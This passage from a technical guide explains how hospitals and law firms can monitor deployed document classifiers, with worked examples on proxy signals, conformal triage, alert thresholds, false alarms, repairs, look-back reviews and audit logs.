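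The monitors detect change, so they would have raised an alert whether the update had made the notes better or worse. Nobody in the study checked the drafts against what had happened during the visits. To find out whether accuracy had fallen, the hospital would need experts to review a sample of notes from before and after the update.

### When the signals mislead

Proxy signals cannot fully replace correct labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that software can detect a change in the documents without labels, but needs labels to detect a change in the link between documents and correct labels. Estimating accuracy on new data without labels also requires extra assumptions about what has changed.

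Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find notes that record a patient's fall. It receives 10,000 notes a month, of which 200 are relevant, and the classifier finds 160 of them. Two things might then happen:

- **The definition widens.** A new safety policy also counts near-falls, which appear in another 300 notes a month. Nobody updates the prompt, and the classifier marks none of these notes.
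- **The hospital takes over a rehabilitation centre.** Many of the centre's notes are long and in Spanish, and falls are more common there. The total stays at 10,000 notes a month, but 600 are now relevant. The classifier is less confident about the Spanish notes but handles them just as well.

| | Before | Definition widens | Centre joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 400 | 400 | 700 |
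| Share of notes in English | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Share marked relevant | 2.4% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Average confidence | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| Disagreement between two prompts | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Precision | 67% | 67% | 86% |
| Recall | 80% | 32% | 80% |

When the definition widens, every proxy signal stays the same because the hospital is running the same classifier on the same kind of notes. An organisation that relied on these signals would miss this harmful change. When the centre joins, every proxy signal moves, so the organisation would investigate even though recall holds and precision improves.

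The confidence figures in the first case are typical of this kind of failure. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that when the correct answers change, a model may stay confident in predictions that are now wrong.

Current practice leaves this gap largely open. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. It finds that monitoring relies heavily on indirect evidence, such as changes in inputs and outputs or scores from an LLM judge. Only two of the 94 sources tracked changes in the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes, understandably, since this requires labels. A hospital buying a monitoring tool should therefore not expect it to detect a revised definition.

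The review also found little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included a test in live use. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking proxy signals against labels for a sample of cases, including cases that the signals did not flag. An organisation that runs regular audits already has most of the data for this. After a year, it can check whether each signal changed in the months when recall fell and drop those that didn't, although the results will be rough if there were only a few declines.

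### Releasing documents without human review

Some organisations use a classifier's scores to decide which documents nobody needs to read. Conformal triage is a way of doing this with a stated error rate, such as 10%. It starts from a set of labelled documents and works as follows:

1. For each labelled document, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high result means that the classifier was badly wrong.
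2. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For each new document, do the same calculation for both possible labels, and keep every label whose result does not exceed the cut-off.
4. If only "not relevant" remains, release the document without review. If only "relevant" remains, flag it for urgent review. If both or neither remain, send it to a person in the ordinary way.

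As long as the new documents come from the same population as the labelled ones, the labels kept will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. But this guarantee covers all documents together, and the errors can fall mostly on the relevant ones. The share of relevant documents for which the method keeps the label "relevant" could be as low as:

1 − error rate / prevalence

If a guarantee caps the overall error rate at 10% and 22.8% of the documents are relevant, the system must correctly identify at least 56% of the relevant ones. If 10% or fewer of the documents are relevant, that minimum falls to zero, so a system could release every relevant document without breaking the guarantee.

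*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with real patients. The researchers took a model that predicts whether someone with lung cancer will die within two years and applied it to 123 patients from a different group, 28 of whom had died. Deaths were rarer in this group than in the model's training group, so they used 31 labelled patients to lower the scores to match the new death rate. They set the cut-off on another 31, tested the result on the remaining 61, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

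| | Original scores | Adjusted scores | Adjusted scores, separate cut-off for each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to a person | 100% | 42.5% | 95.6% |
| Share of the patients who died that the system released | 0% | 39% | 1.7% |

The adjustment seemed to cut the human workload by more than half. Overall coverage, the share of patients whose correct outcome was among the labels kept, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. A hospital that monitored only workload and coverage would have considered the change a success, even though the system was now releasing 39% of the patients who went on to die. The guarantee still held because it applied to patients overall, not to that group specifically.

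The study is small, and its exact figures would not apply to documents. The adjustment also does not always cause the errors. A second model, based on features of medical images, released about 41% of the patients who died, whether or not the adjustment was used.

Setting a separate cut-off for each outcome protects the rare cases, but at a 10% error rate the method needs at least nine labelled cases of the rare outcome before it can release anyone. In the lung cancer data, a random sample of 51 patients would have contained at least nine deaths about 91% of the time. In a collection where 2% of documents are relevant, a reviewer would need to label about 650 documents to have the same chance of finding at least nine relevant ones. Nine cases would still be far too few to measure how many relevant documents the method releases.

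A separate cut-off for relevant documents also keeps its guarantee when only prevalence changes, because it does not depend on how many irrelevant documents arrive. New kinds of relevant document can still weaken the guarantee, and the classifier's scores may not show this. An organisation that releases documents automatically should therefore have people label a random sample of the released documents for as long as the system runs. It should report both the share of all relevant documents that it releases and the workload it saves.

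## Setting alerts and acting on them

An alert is a rule that ties a measurement to a named person and an action, such as "If the audit finds that the classifier missed 17 of 100 relevant notes, Dr Lee labels another sample within two working days." A colleague can check afterwards whether Dr Lee did it. An observation such as "Recall looks low this month" is not an alert because it doesn't assign anyone an action.

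Each monitoring plan at Stanford Health Care states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what that person should do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*). The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that share responsibility for each model between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. An investigation may need all three, but the alert should go to one of them, with a deputy for holidays, because otherwise each may assume that another is dealing with it.

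Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built a dashboard called VAMOS for monitoring AI systems. Peter Embi, who leads the project, says in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* that staff can set safety bounds for each metric and, when one is breached, investigate the cause, correct the model, notify teams or pause the algorithm. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) held nine design sessions and eight interviews to learn what staff needed from the dashboard (*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*). One difficulty was that the people who have to respond work in different parts of the health system. The study offers evidence on dashboard design, but doesn't show that VAMOS catches declines sooner.

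### False alarms and delay

A lower alert limit catches declines sooner but gives more false alarms. In the earlier example, a hospital audits 100 patient messages a week, and its classifier normally sends 5% of messages to the wrong department. The table shows what happens at different limits if the error rate doubles to 10%.

| Errors that trigger an alert | Average wait after the error rate doubles | Average time between false alerts |
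|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 10 | 1.8 weeks | 35 weeks |
| 12 | 3.4 weeks | 4.5 years |
| 14 | 8 weeks | about 40 years |

The right limit depends on how much harm each day of delay causes. Suppose the hospital receives 2,000 messages a week, so the decline sends an extra 100 a week, or about 14 a day, to the wrong place. With a limit of 10 errors instead of 12, the hospital would detect the decline about 11 days sooner and avoid about 155 misdirected messages each time accuracy falls this far. It would also get about 1.2 more false alerts a year. If such a decline happens every two years, the hospital avoids about 60 misdirected messages for each extra false alert. The lower limit is worth the extra false alerts if the messages report chest pain, but probably not if they ask about parking.

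*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends setting a target for average detection time in proportion to the risk, stating how many false alarms and misses the organisation will tolerate, and revising the limits after any major change to the system.

### Many charts, many false alarms

A hospital that checks 40 control charts every week, each at the 5% significance level, will get about two false alerts a week, or 104 a year. If accuracy falls once in that year, staff have to pick out one real alert from about a hundred false ones. At a 0.3% level, roughly that of a three-sigma chart, the same 40 charts give about six false alerts a year.

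A team can also limit false alarms by setting their probability for a whole monitoring period. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored two AI tools for reading chest X-rays at NHS sites. They simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing had changed for each finding the tools could report, and set the limit so that about 5% of the runs would raise a false alarm. If the period were a year, forty charts set this way would give about two false alerts a year instead of two a week.

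The usual cut-offs for drift detectors don't control how often false alarms occur. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors daily for 30 days on census records that had not changed. The population stability index, with a cut-off of 0.2, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300. Singh also tested a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The paper's detailed counts are identical with and without the correction, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that it greatly reduced false alarms from the other detectors.

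A hospital can also set alerts on fewer charts. If only five of the 40 have alerts, set at the 0.3% level, and staff consult the other 35 only during an investigation, false alerts fall to less than one a year. The five should cover any clinic or category where a decline would do serious harm.

Alerts with a common cause can be combined into one. If scanning software starts to misread letters, the share of dictionary words, the share of refusals and the share of documents marked relevant may all change on the same day. With separate alerts, three people could each start investigating the same fault. Grouping such alerts requires knowing which measurements depend on which software. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) argues that most monitoring methods ignore this kind of information about the surrounding system.

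Quickly checking a second sample before investigating can reduce both delay and false alarms. Suppose that when at least 10 of the week's 100 messages are misclassified, staff label another 100 within a day or two, and the hospital investigates only if at least 8 of those are also misclassified. After the error rate doubles, the average wait is about 2.3 weeks plus the labelling time, and a false investigation happens about once in five years. Both figures are better than with a single limit of 12 errors. However, staff label an extra 100 messages about three times every two years when nothing is wrong. The second sample has to be new, because the first was followed up only because it had unusually many errors.

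### What happens when alerts are usually false

People who receive too many false alerts stop responding to them. In interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), engineers said that false alerts caused fatigue and led colleagues to silence alerts, which could hide real declines. One described an internal tool that might show that an alert had fired 1,000 times and staff had ignored it 45% of the time. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), adds that on-call engineers investigated only a fraction of data-quality alerts.

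The 91 practitioners surveyed in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) also reported alert fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds. All of this evidence is self-reported, mostly from outside law and medicine, and none of it measures how many real declines practitioners missed. It is still a good reason to record what staff do about each alert. If nobody has acted on an alert in a year, the organisation should change its threshold or remove it.

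Every false alert takes up the time of the staff who would have to deal with a real one, and more automation won't solve this soon. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found that software does much of the detecting and notifying, while investigating and responding still depend heavily on staff.

### A warning and a stop

Two levels of alert are enough for most classifiers. A warning means accuracy has probably fallen below the baseline result, and it starts an investigation while the classifier keeps running. A stop means accuracy may have fallen below the pass mark, and it returns documents to human review.

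Suppose a hospital's classifier had 90% recall in its baseline test, the pass mark is 80%, and each audit includes 100 relevant notes. The hospital sets the warning at 17 missed notes, because the classifier would miss that many or more in only about one audit in 50 if its recall were still 90%. The hospital sets the stop at 21 missed notes, where estimated recall falls below the pass mark.

| True recall | Chance that an audit triggers at least a warning | Chance that it triggers a stop |
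|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 33% | 7% |
| 80% | 81% | 44% |
| 75% | 98% | 85% |

The hospital could instead stop using the classifier only when the whole confidence interval lies below 80%, which takes 28 missed notes. But if recall had fallen to 75%, an audit would trigger a stop only 28% of the time under this rule. The rule lets a failing classifier run until the evidence against it is strong, so it is a poor choice where misses do serious harm.

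The two levels work well here because the baseline result is ten points above the pass mark. If the classifier had started at 82% recall, about one audit in four would trigger a stop even without any decline. A classifier that barely passes therefore needs much larger audits.

The organisation can suspend the classifier the same day, without an audit, if, for example, the model refuses a tenth of the documents or the text extraction fails. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* suggests choosing in advance two or three conditions that automatically prompt a review, such as worsening results in one group of patients.

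Stopping the classifier is realistic only if people can take over its work. If a reviewer reads 100 notes an hour, 10,000 notes a week would take 100 hours. A hospital without those hours can plan a partial stop, such as suspending the classifier only for the clinic where it fails. A law firm can often pause document production instead, if the court's deadline allows.

### From alert to restart

The first step is to look for faults in the data or software, because these checks are quick and the classifier may be working properly. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes the Oralytics trial, in which an algorithm decided when an app should send prompts to participants. Staff noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working properly, but another program had not waited long enough for the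 schedules and had sent out blank ones. The team fixed the fault the next business day and recorded which participants and decisions it had affected.

After an alert, someone should compare the number of documents received with the number classified, open a few recent files, and check the current configuration against the last one that worked. Rerunning the fixed test set can show whether the model, prompt or software has changed. If the results are unchanged, the cause is more likely to be new documents, a revised definition, or a new person labelling the audit sample.

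The next step is to label a targeted sample. If 14 of 21 missed notes came from a clinic that supplies a tenth of all notes, the next 100 notes labeled should come from that clinic. These labels help find the cause, but they can't be used to estimate overall recall.

The right repair depends on the cause:

| Cause | Repair | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Roll back to the previous version | Works only until the vendor retires that version |
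| A revised definition | Rewrite the prompt and correct the test labels | Rolling back would not help |
| Lower scores for all documents, in the same order | Lower the threshold | Check precision as well as recall |
| Faulty text extraction | Repair the software and re-run the affected files | A new prompt cannot restore missing text |
| A new kind of document | Send those documents to people | The software must be able to recognise them |
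| Unknown | Suspend the classifier | Keep labelling its answers to find the cause |

Kellogg and colleagues point out that better prompts or tools can often correct a problem without changing the model. They add that one fix may not work for every task that uses the model, so each task needs its own check.

Before the repaired classifier returns to use, it should pass the fixed test set and then a fresh random sample of current documents, under the same rule as in the baseline test. Neither test can include documents that guided the repair. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, sensibly advises setting shutdown criteria before deployment, but its flow chart leads from the repair straight back to live use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a safer procedure for a hospital imaging platform, in which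 a breach triggers re-validation in "silent mode", without affecting care, and then a rollback if the problem remains.

A repair can also fail later. A CUSUM chart will show the failure sooner if its total restarts at half the alert limit instead of zero.

### Looking back at documents already classified

Repairing the classifier does not correct the documents it has already misclassified, so the organization also needs a look-back review to find and correct them. The review has to start from the date when accuracy fell, which may be weeks before the alert.

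If the cause has a known date, such as that of a model update, the review starts from that date. Otherwise, a CUSUM chart gives a rough starting point, because the decline probably began soon after the chart's running total was last at zero. In the earlier example, that was week 1, and the alert came in week 6. A more cautious review goes back to the last audit with a good result. If that audit was in February and the alert came in June, labelling a sample from April may show which half of the period needs closer review.

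Suppose an update lowered a hospital classifier's recall from 80% to 60% for six weeks, as in the earlier example with 10,000 notes a week. The classifier discarded about 59,000 notes in that time, too many to read. The hospital can run the repaired classifier over them and have staff read only the notes it now marks relevant. If the repair restores the old accuracy without losing any notes that the faulty version found, the classifier will mark about 360 notes, 240 of them relevant. Recall for those weeks then returns to 80%, and another 240 relevant notes remain undiscovered, as they would have without the fault. Staff can check whether the re-run worked by reading a random sample of the notes still discarded.

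When the fault produced false positives, the review should cover the documents marked relevant, starting with any that someone has already acted on or sent outside the organisation. If a law firm has handed over privileged documents by mistake, it should ask for them back at once.

Whom to tell depends on what the review finds:

- **The court and the other side**, if a production was materially incomplete or the case has an order on AI review that requires notice.
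- **The client**, if the error could affect the case.
- **Patients and their doctors**, if a missed note may have delayed care.
- **A regulator**, if medical device law or the EU AI Act requires a report.

The plan should name the person who decides, such as the general counsel or the patient safety officer. That person should hear about a stop on the day it happens, because some of these duties begin when the organisation learns of the problem.

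### What to log

A look-back review is possible only if the records still exist. Luis and colleagues could report two of their three kinds of monitoring at only one site, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and they extracted the other site's data too late. With the 12-error limit, about a quarter of declines that double the error rate would go unnoticed for more than four weeks. The hospital would need to keep records for about 13 weeks, plus the time the investigation takes, to reach back to the start of 99% of such declines.

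Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single chronological log that covers people's decisions as well as technical events. For a document classifier, it would need at least the following:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt, settings, threshold and extraction software, with the date of each change | Finding out what was running on a given day |
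| Document ID, date, label and score | Listing the documents to re-examine |
| A fingerprint of the extracted text (a short code computed from it) | Showing whether the model received the same text as before |
| Audit labels, and who gave them | Telling a real decline from a change of labeller |
| Approvals, and who may roll back or suspend the classifier | Acting quickly, and explaining the decision later |
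| Each alert, who handled it, the evidence, the decision and any follow-up | Showing that the organisation responded |

In their design, each entry includes a code computed from the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. They suggest adding digital signatures or an outside timestamp, because someone who controls the whole file could still recompute every code. They also stress that a log shows the order of events but cannot prove that one caused another. If an update came two days before a decline, the hospital still has to test whether the update caused it.

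### Who does what

The vendor knows when the model changes, but only the user has the documents, the local definition of the category and the correct labels. So the user has to run the audits, set the limits and decide when to stop. The vendor should give notice of each change and its exact date, keep the previous version available for a time, and report faults it finds elsewhere. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing these tasks explicitly when buying the system. Small customers may have little power to change a large vendor's terms, so they should at least find out which of these commitments are missing and run the fixed test set more often to compensate.

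Responsibility is often unclear inside the organisation too. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found through interviews that most of the institutions it studied monitored their models by ad hoc methods. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that his hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then decided to check each model at least once a year. Even if a yearly check catches every decline, one that starts at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average.
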